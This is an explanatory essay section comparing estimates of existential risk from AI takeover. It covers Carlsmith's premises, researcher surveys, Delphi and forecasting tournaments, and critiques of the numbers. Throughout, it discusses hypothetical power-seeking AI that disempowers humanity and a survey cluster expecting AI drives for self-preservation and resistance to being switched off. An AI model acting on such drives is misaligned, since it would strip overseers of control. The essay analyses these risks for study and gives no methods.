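Christiano warned that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The numbers already accounted for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a takeover. When a reader asked about a world without such efforts, he guessed a 50% chance of takeover by the AI systems that people build, compared with his original 15%. So he expected ordinary efforts at prevention to remove about 70% of that risk. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover was perhaps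 80–90%.

He was not sure that "no effort" had a definite meaning, because it is hard to separate regulation from the precautions companies take to sell a good product. The reader he was answering put the risk above 95% if there is no effective response. For someone with that view, almost any change in p(doom) has to come from a change in how well they expect people to respond.

### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

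The main objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is that they commit what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". A forecaster divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate-sounding probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is far too low. The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump won.

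Carlsmith described in his own report how multiplying the probabilities of premises can give too low a total. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they judge a later one. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. The conclusion may also be true even if one of the premises is false, which makes the product a lower bound.

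In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares pointed out that someone who tries to be "reasonably uncertain" will drift towards 50% at each step, and so towards 1 in 2ⁿ for an argument with n steps. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares worried that this number had come mostly from the form of the argument, and did not think Carlsmith had done enough to address the problem.

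An example with invented numbers shows the effect of failing to condition on earlier steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world's institutions are competent at handling AI. If they are competent, there is a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and, after such a failure, a 10% chance that humans lose control. If they are incompetent, both chances are 90%. A careless forecaster who considers the two events separately would put each at 50% and multiply to get 25%. But a trillion-dollar failure is strong evidence that the institutions are incompetent, so the chance of losing control after one is 82%, and the correct total is 41%.

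This complicates the response argument, because a disaster big enough to alarm everybody is also a sign that the world is bad at preventing AI disasters, and so perhaps bad at stopping the next one. But frightened people may also do better than they did before, so a good estimate has to weigh both effects. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said that he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment premise to reflect a closer connection between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses everything. He still thought some of the uncertainties had little to do with each other, such as how easy AI is to align and how well civilisation responds.

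Soares also tried the exercise himself. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter argument with three premises, and Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He then filled in the six-premise version off the cuff and got 69%. He had lost eight points just by using more steps, even though he was writing about that very trap. (He thought both totals were too low.)

But eight points is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%. Even on the same three premises, Carlsmith's total was about 5%, the product of 65%, 35% and 20%. This suggests that most of the disagreement is about AI and about people, and Soares agreed that such a large gap implied disagreement of that kind. The bias could still have affected Carlsmith's numbers, because he had grown used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions.

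Carlsmith replied more generally that some events really do need many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. In such cases, he said, a forecaster ought to multiply the probabilities. He argued that the skill lies in dividing an argument into as many separate uncertainties as it has. In a comment on the EA Forum under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. Hubinger's "more than 10%" also depends on somebody building a dangerous system, the system turning against people and nobody stopping it in time, but readers cannot see what he assumed about each step or whether he allowed for the connections between them.

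Soares wanted people to keep estimating in steps, but to break down survival as well as catastrophe. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% yields a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might well survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem in 15 years. That is a fair criticism of the example, but Soares is still right that this method will tend to make whichever outcome gets the long list of requirements look unlikely.

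So the bias can also raise p(doom). A pessimist could make a successful response look almost impossible by adding steps for public attention, legislation, a treaty and enforcement to the first section's chain of warning, recognition and action. That would be the same mistake if the steps are closely connected, as they might be when a frightened public pushes for all of them at once.

### What superforecasters made of the premises

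Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions), asked a group of them to review Carlsmith's report and score his premises. The forecasters first worked alone. Later they could see and challenge each other's views on a shared platform, and in May 2023 they had a last chance to change their answers. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* presents the medians, which stand here beside his own numbers and the ones Soares gave off the cuff:

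| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more worried about the technology than Carlsmith had been. Multiplying their first three rows gives a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find the safe ones much harder to make, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. But they expected things to go much better after that. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 26% chance that such a situation leads to a trillion dollars of damage and then to the permanent loss of human power, while theirs imply about 1.3%. Combining their numbers for the first three premises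 with his for the last three would give a total of 10%.

The superforecasters' 40% for the catastrophe premise has a different explanation. The median forecaster thought that if humanity permanently lost power to AI systems, the result would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. The same disagreement over definitions came up with Cappelen and colleagues' four outcomes. Here it lowers the superforecasters' total by more than half without involving any prediction about AI.

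The group's overall probability for all six premises together was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying its medians for each premise. Multiplying medians can produce such a gap even when no forecaster makes a mistake. The gap may also reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, and Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether their direct estimates differed from their own products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives 4%. The forecasters' own totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. The 1% is therefore a better guide to what the group believed than the 0.2%.

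On a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Their 1% estimate for 2070 rises only to 1.25% assuming that APS systems can be built, which they thought 80% likely. Part of the difference must come from the extra 130 years. Part may also come from asking about the outcome in one step, and from asking about AGI rather than APS systems. The forecasters treated the two as very different, giving AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070.

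Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. He was mostly unpersuaded by the forecasters' written arguments, he was unsure how far their skill extends to questions decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. But he admitted that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least somewhat less worried.

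The three columns also show how much of the spread in p(doom) can come from expectations about correction. The premises on high-impact failures and disempowerment multiply to 1.3% for the superforecasters, 26% for Carlsmith and 90% for Soares, a range of about seventyfold. The remaining premises multiply to 17%, 20% and 77%, a range of less than fivefold.

That disagreement is only partly about politics. Soares expects society to squander its warnings, but he also thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, or would become able to very soon. People would therefore rarely get a warning of that size in time to respond. Someone who trusted governments completely could accept this view of the technology and still put the probability of disempowerment close to his 95%.

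## Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, many people answer the same question, so their answers are easier to compare than those of Hinton and Amodei, who answered different questions. Surveys also include people whom no journalist has asked for a p(doom).

In the newest survey, reported in November by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Three years earlier, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 38% a faster one. The two questions differ, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it appears. A researcher may also want governments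 to step in and slow development while being quite sure that they won't.

### One question in three wordings

The most cited survey on the probability of catastrophe is still the one Katja Grace led in 2023 for AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. In October 2023 her team wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. They ran the survey again in 2024, but a year later AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed those results as "coming soon".

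Nearly every respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they gave different causes or periods:

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
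| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Respondents also divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction), assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The extremely bad outcome received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

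The means in the table are two to three times the medians because a probability cannot fall below zero. When the median is 5%, half the answers lie between 0% and 5%, but the other half can be as high as 100%. Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 75%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 16%, and four of the nine gave at least 10%, which is similar to the real survey results. If the highest answer rises from 75% to 99%, the mean rises to almost 19% and the median doesn't change.

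A newspaper could therefore accurately report a 5% risk, a 16% risk, or that nearly half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster. The median, 5%, describes a typical researcher. The mean, 16%, is the right probability for someone who thinks one of the researchers is exactly right but has no idea which.

### How the wording changed the answers

Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so those outcomes cannot be more likely through loss of control than through AI advances in general. But respondents asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities than those asked about AI advances in general. No individual gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one version of the question. But Grace's team assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The gap between the two means is about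 2.7 standard errors, which would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had a similar gap.

Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. People often find a detailed story more likely than a vague one that includes it, because the detailed story is easier to picture. Here a few extra words made the threat more concrete and raised the estimates, though they gave respondents no new information about AI.

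Restricting the question to the next 100 years lowered the mean by less than two points and left the median unchanged. The effect may be small because researchers think nearly all the danger lies in this century, or because they paid little attention to the period. The conditional question, which assumed that machines surpass people at everything, produced a mean of 9%, compared with 16.2% for the question without that assumption. This is odd, because the assumption should raise the risk if it changes it at all. Respondents to the conditional question had to divide points among good outcomes as well as bad ones, which may have reminded them of the good ones.

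Wording affected the forecasts of AI progress even more. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047 and could take over every *occupation* by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues also cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and their estimates may vary less, but their 5% is not a precise measurement.

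Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median estimates of extinction risk stayed at 5% and 10%, and the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Losing 13 years of preparation should worry anyone who thinks governments respond slowly. Researchers may have come to think the problem was easier, or expected a better response now that ChatGPT had got politicians' attention. Or 5% may be the number people give when they mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out". The survey had no question that could distinguish between these explanations.

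Asking the same people repeatedly would show more clearly how their opinions react to events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute did this in 2026, when members of its panel updated their 2025 forecasts of AI's effect on human society by 2040.

AI researchers also have no particular track record as forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In 2023, respondents expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems were producing hundreds of mathematical results. Knowing how to train a neural network helps even less in predicting whether legislatures will act in time. Respondents had to make some assumption about that to answer the extinction questions, and none of the question wordings specified one.

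### Who chose to answer

The survey's results could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to take part, since 85% of those invited did not respond. In a comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano wrote that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe might be only 20%, rather than the 40% or so in the survey. For example, if 180 of 1,000 invited researchers were worried, and a third of them responded compared with a ninth of the others, the survey would get 60 answers from worried researchers and 91 from the rest. The response rate would be 15%, as in the real survey, and 40% of the answers would come from worried researchers, although they made up only 18% of those invited.

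AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question continued to the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of alarm about AI. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%, perhaps because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

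The team also looked up public information about samples of people who did and did not respond. Industry researchers were 61% as likely to take part as the average, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, so the survey underrepresents the people closest to the frontier. But industry and academic researchers had the same median estimate. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also somewhat less likely to respond, and their median estimate was 10%, so a more representative sample might have produced slightly higher estimates.

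A survey at Harvard shows how much self-selection can affect estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event on the subject a nearly identical question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times that of the AI researchers. Two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference. The organisers also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question, which could have led people to imagine AI advancing with nobody trying to stop it.

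### Estimates with and without mitigation

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked experts to imagine two scenarios, one in which the world makes an effort and one in which it doesn't. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and surveyed them in three rounds between September and November 2025. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own.

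Each expert considered only those of 24 risks that he or she knew about, and divided 100 points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add nothing specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

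| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | About 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | About 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | About 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% | About 58% |

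The experts therefore expected an affordable effort to remove about half the risk. That share is about the same as in Ord's estimates and smaller than in Christiano's 2023 estimates.

But nobody asked the Delphi experts how likely the effort was. If it has an even chance of happening, the figure for dangerous capabilities is about 17%, halfway between 21.5% without the effort and 12% with it. Even if governments and companies were certain to make the effort, it would lower the risk by 9.5 points, less than the 12% that would remain. Pichai could fairly reply that a frightened humanity would do much more than is pragmatic and cost-effective, and the experts did not consider such a response.

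Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would influence the answers. One expert may therefore have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing system. Almost anyone asked for a second estimate "with mitigations" will also give a lower one. The drop between the two estimates is decent evidence that these experts think the risks are manageable to some degree, but its exact size is unreliable.

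In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold, which is a tenth of Carlsmith's trillion dollars. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions", but a very expensive computer failure that killed nobody would also have counted. Many of the events in the study would therefore be warning shots, and the results suggest that the world may well get one before 2031.

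Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These risks overlap too heavily to be treated as independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more. An AI that helps somebody build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a reckless race between companies would make several of the other risks worse at once. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against reading the results as showing that it is high.

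The panel may also have been more worried than most experts, because many members had volunteered and each judged the dangers in their own specialty, which people tend to take seriously. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities for 2030, but those were for disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people.

The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, but thought users and the general public were the most exposed. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while everybody shares the benefit. This may explain why racing shows the largest fall in the table. Most of the danger from racing disappears if everybody makes an effort, but the scenario assumes that they do, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not.

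### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind p(doom) estimates. He emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in machine learning, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in AI safety. He asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements but did not ask for their p(doom).

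The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly. Those in the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters are fairly loose. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least one in five must have agreed with both.

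People in the tool cluster tended to know less about AI safety. Field tested familiarity with concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the kind of power-seeking Carlsmith worried about. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

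Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be partly true, but he found a correlation of only 0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Field's experiment is a better test because he assigned the reading at random. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the warnings did not do significantly better than the news article. The reading took only a few minutes, but the result gives little support to the hope that experts will agree once someone explains the argument to them.

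The statement about switching AI off applies the response argument to a single machine. Overall, 35% of respondents agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the academics averaged 2.9 and the safety researchers 1.3, one of the widest gaps in the survey. Anyone who thinks the switch will always work has good reason to give a low p(doom), if the people in charge of it notice the danger and are willing to use it before a competitor's system takes over the work.

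## Forecasting tournaments and their track record

Researchers who answered Grace's survey worked alone and received $50 whether or not their forecasts come true. In a forecasting tournament, participants spend weeks or months on the questions, argue with one another, revise their answers, and earn a score on every question whose answer becomes known. Readers can then judge the forecasters by their scores, which are a better guide than reputation.

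Organisers need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One such rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. Somebody who privately thinks there is a 30% chance of rain can expect an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 30%, and 0.25 for saying either 10% or 50%. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. But organisers can't score a forecast about 2100 until then, and nobody would be left to score one if humans went extinct.

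### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Ezra Karger, an economist who helps run the institute, described the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the last stage each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation during the tournament.

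The institute set aside money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-term forecasts. It also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates found their explanations most useful. For questions about the distant future, it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what the superforecasters and experts will say. Karger's team had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved soon. People paid to match superforecasters did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. However, the tournament's headline figures are participants' own opinions, which they gave for no reward alongside their predictions of others' answers.

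The institute and Rose Hadshar published the final medians for AI on the EA Forum:

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: over 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction: fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

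Neither outcome includes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, which may be why the AI experts' 3% is below the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey.

Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes by 2100 at about 0.004%, so the experts were not simply more nervous about everything. The two groups also gave fairly close dates for an advanced AI system, which the institute defined by a long list of abilities. The AI experts expected one by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the real disagreement was over whether regulators would step in and whether the progress would bring risks. Some participants wrote that people would refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems because that would look dangerous, while others wrote that people would do it anyway because it was so efficient.

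People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. If so, a person's p(doom) depends partly on an opinion about humanity's ability to cope that they held before thinking about AI.

### Four months of argument

Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that the tournament did not fulfil its organisers' hope of combining the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce good predictions. Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from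 twelve times at the start.

Karger puts little weight even on that much convergence, because the news may have changed people's minds and many experts left early. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Several participants complained there about hasty notes, anonymous teammates and slow replies. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. Karger watched exchanges in which an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster would answer that these were only one philosopher's opinion.

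Both groups may also have been more worried than the people they were supposed to represent. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement takes AI risk very seriously. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they didn't think the risks were real.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation for the stalemate, that people look for evidence confirming their views when no result will embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is some way off. A later debate the institute organised between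 concerned and sceptical forecasters also closed little of the gap, although the participants spent far longer on AI.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

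| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Together, the four results probably favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one, the same range as each result alone, because all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If the results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

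The forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and expected machines to be removing many times more carbon dioxide from the air than they were in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts.

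The institute had hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would help show whom to believe about the long-term ones, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Some very good forecasters are very worried. Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record, has put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe comes first.

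In August and September 2025, just after the Olympiad result, the institute asked another group of experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical questions worth $1 million each. They gave it a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Victoria Bazir. In November 2026, AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given about a 5% chance of this happening so soon.

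Someone who underestimated the speed of AI progress should probably raise their p(doom), and the tournament gives some idea of how much. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So even when superforecasters assumed AGI would arrive, they were less worried than experts who made no such assumption. Most of their disagreement must be about what happens once AGI exists, including how people respond to it, which benchmark scores can't settle.

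### What the expert panel expected in 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks, so the panel is broader than the tournament's group of AI experts.

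*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the panel's newest estimates of catastrophic risk, which the institute collected between 19 May and 10 June. It again defined a catastrophe as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, a far higher threshold than the Delphi study's, and asked about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

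| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

After the Riemann proof, "only a capable assistant" poorly describes AI in late 2026, at least in mathematics, so the lower row looks more relevant. But its figures for 2050 and 2100 are no higher than those the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The two groups are too different for this comparison to prove that experts have become less alarmed, but it is no evidence that four years of surprises have made them more alarmed.

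Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. Some forecasters nevertheless expected, in line with the response argument, that warning events would lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died.

The panel also estimated when such a warning might come. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, it had an even chance of happening by 2035. For the experts, that implies about a 31% chance of one by 2035, which is bad news for anyone who expects rapid progress by 2030 and is relying on a disaster of that size to prompt governments to act.

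Governments may act without a disaster. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

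### Bets that nobody can collect

In a prediction market, a "yes" share pays, say, $1 if an event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs 10 cents, anybody who thinks the event is more than 10% likely can expect to profit by buying one. Their purchases push up the price until it roughly matches how likely traders think the event is.

This doesn't work for extinction, because winning traders would not be alive to collect. A "yes" share is worthless whatever happens, so even a trader who is certain of doom has no reason to buy one. Pushing the "yes" price down means buying "no", which ties up money until the deadline. At 4% interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth about five and a half cents today, so a self-interested trader wouldn't pay more than that for a "no" share, even if survival were certain. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, such traders have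 no reason to correct a "yes" price for extinction by 2100 anywhere between almost nothing and about 94 cents.

On the forecasting site Manifold, a question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 4% in a list beside *Public opinion, late 2025*. Manifold users bet play money, and a correct bet on "no" at 96 would have earned about 1% a year. The 4% could be a sincere estimate, or it could be too high because users had little to gain by correcting it.

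Metaculus avoids the interest problem because it awards points for accuracy and has no market price. Around the time the institute published the tournament's results, Metaculus users put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 1.9% and an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at about 4%. But a user who cares only about points should answer close to zero on extinction, because they can't lose points if it happens. Pessimists can instead bet by borrowing money now and promising to repay more if the world survives. The interest rate they accept partly reflects their beliefs, but also how badly they need the money.

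### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the 2022 tournament was the best exercise of its kind but that governments should not rely on its numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability, and that there are only three ways to do so.

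One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as an insurer does with drivers. This requires a reference class, a set of events similar enough to the one in question. Forecasters have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or control it. Another way is to use a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can estimate the risk from physics and the frequency of smaller impacts. Nobody has an equivalent theory for estimating the risk from AI.

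The remaining way is to trust the judgement of people with good track records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no track record can show whether somebody is good at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If a one-in-a-million event does not happen, the Brier penalty for a 1% forecast is only 0.0001. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, or a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

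The experiment by Karger's team that Grace and colleagues cite suggests that the problem is serious. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million after people saw the odds of other unlikely events. The lower estimate isn't obviously better, because when the team removed the least likely events from the list, several people picked the lowest number left. Nobody has repeated the test with superforecasters or AI experts, who may be harder to sway.

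The organisers had anticipated much of this. Months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk".

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they argue that the estimates are probably too high. They say that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which is plausible. They also say that the logarithmic scoring rule encourages forecasters to err upwards, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens. But after an extinction, no one would be left to score the forecasts. They add that anyone who must use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts', but a year later the superforecasters turned out to have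 been more wrong than the experts about AI progress.

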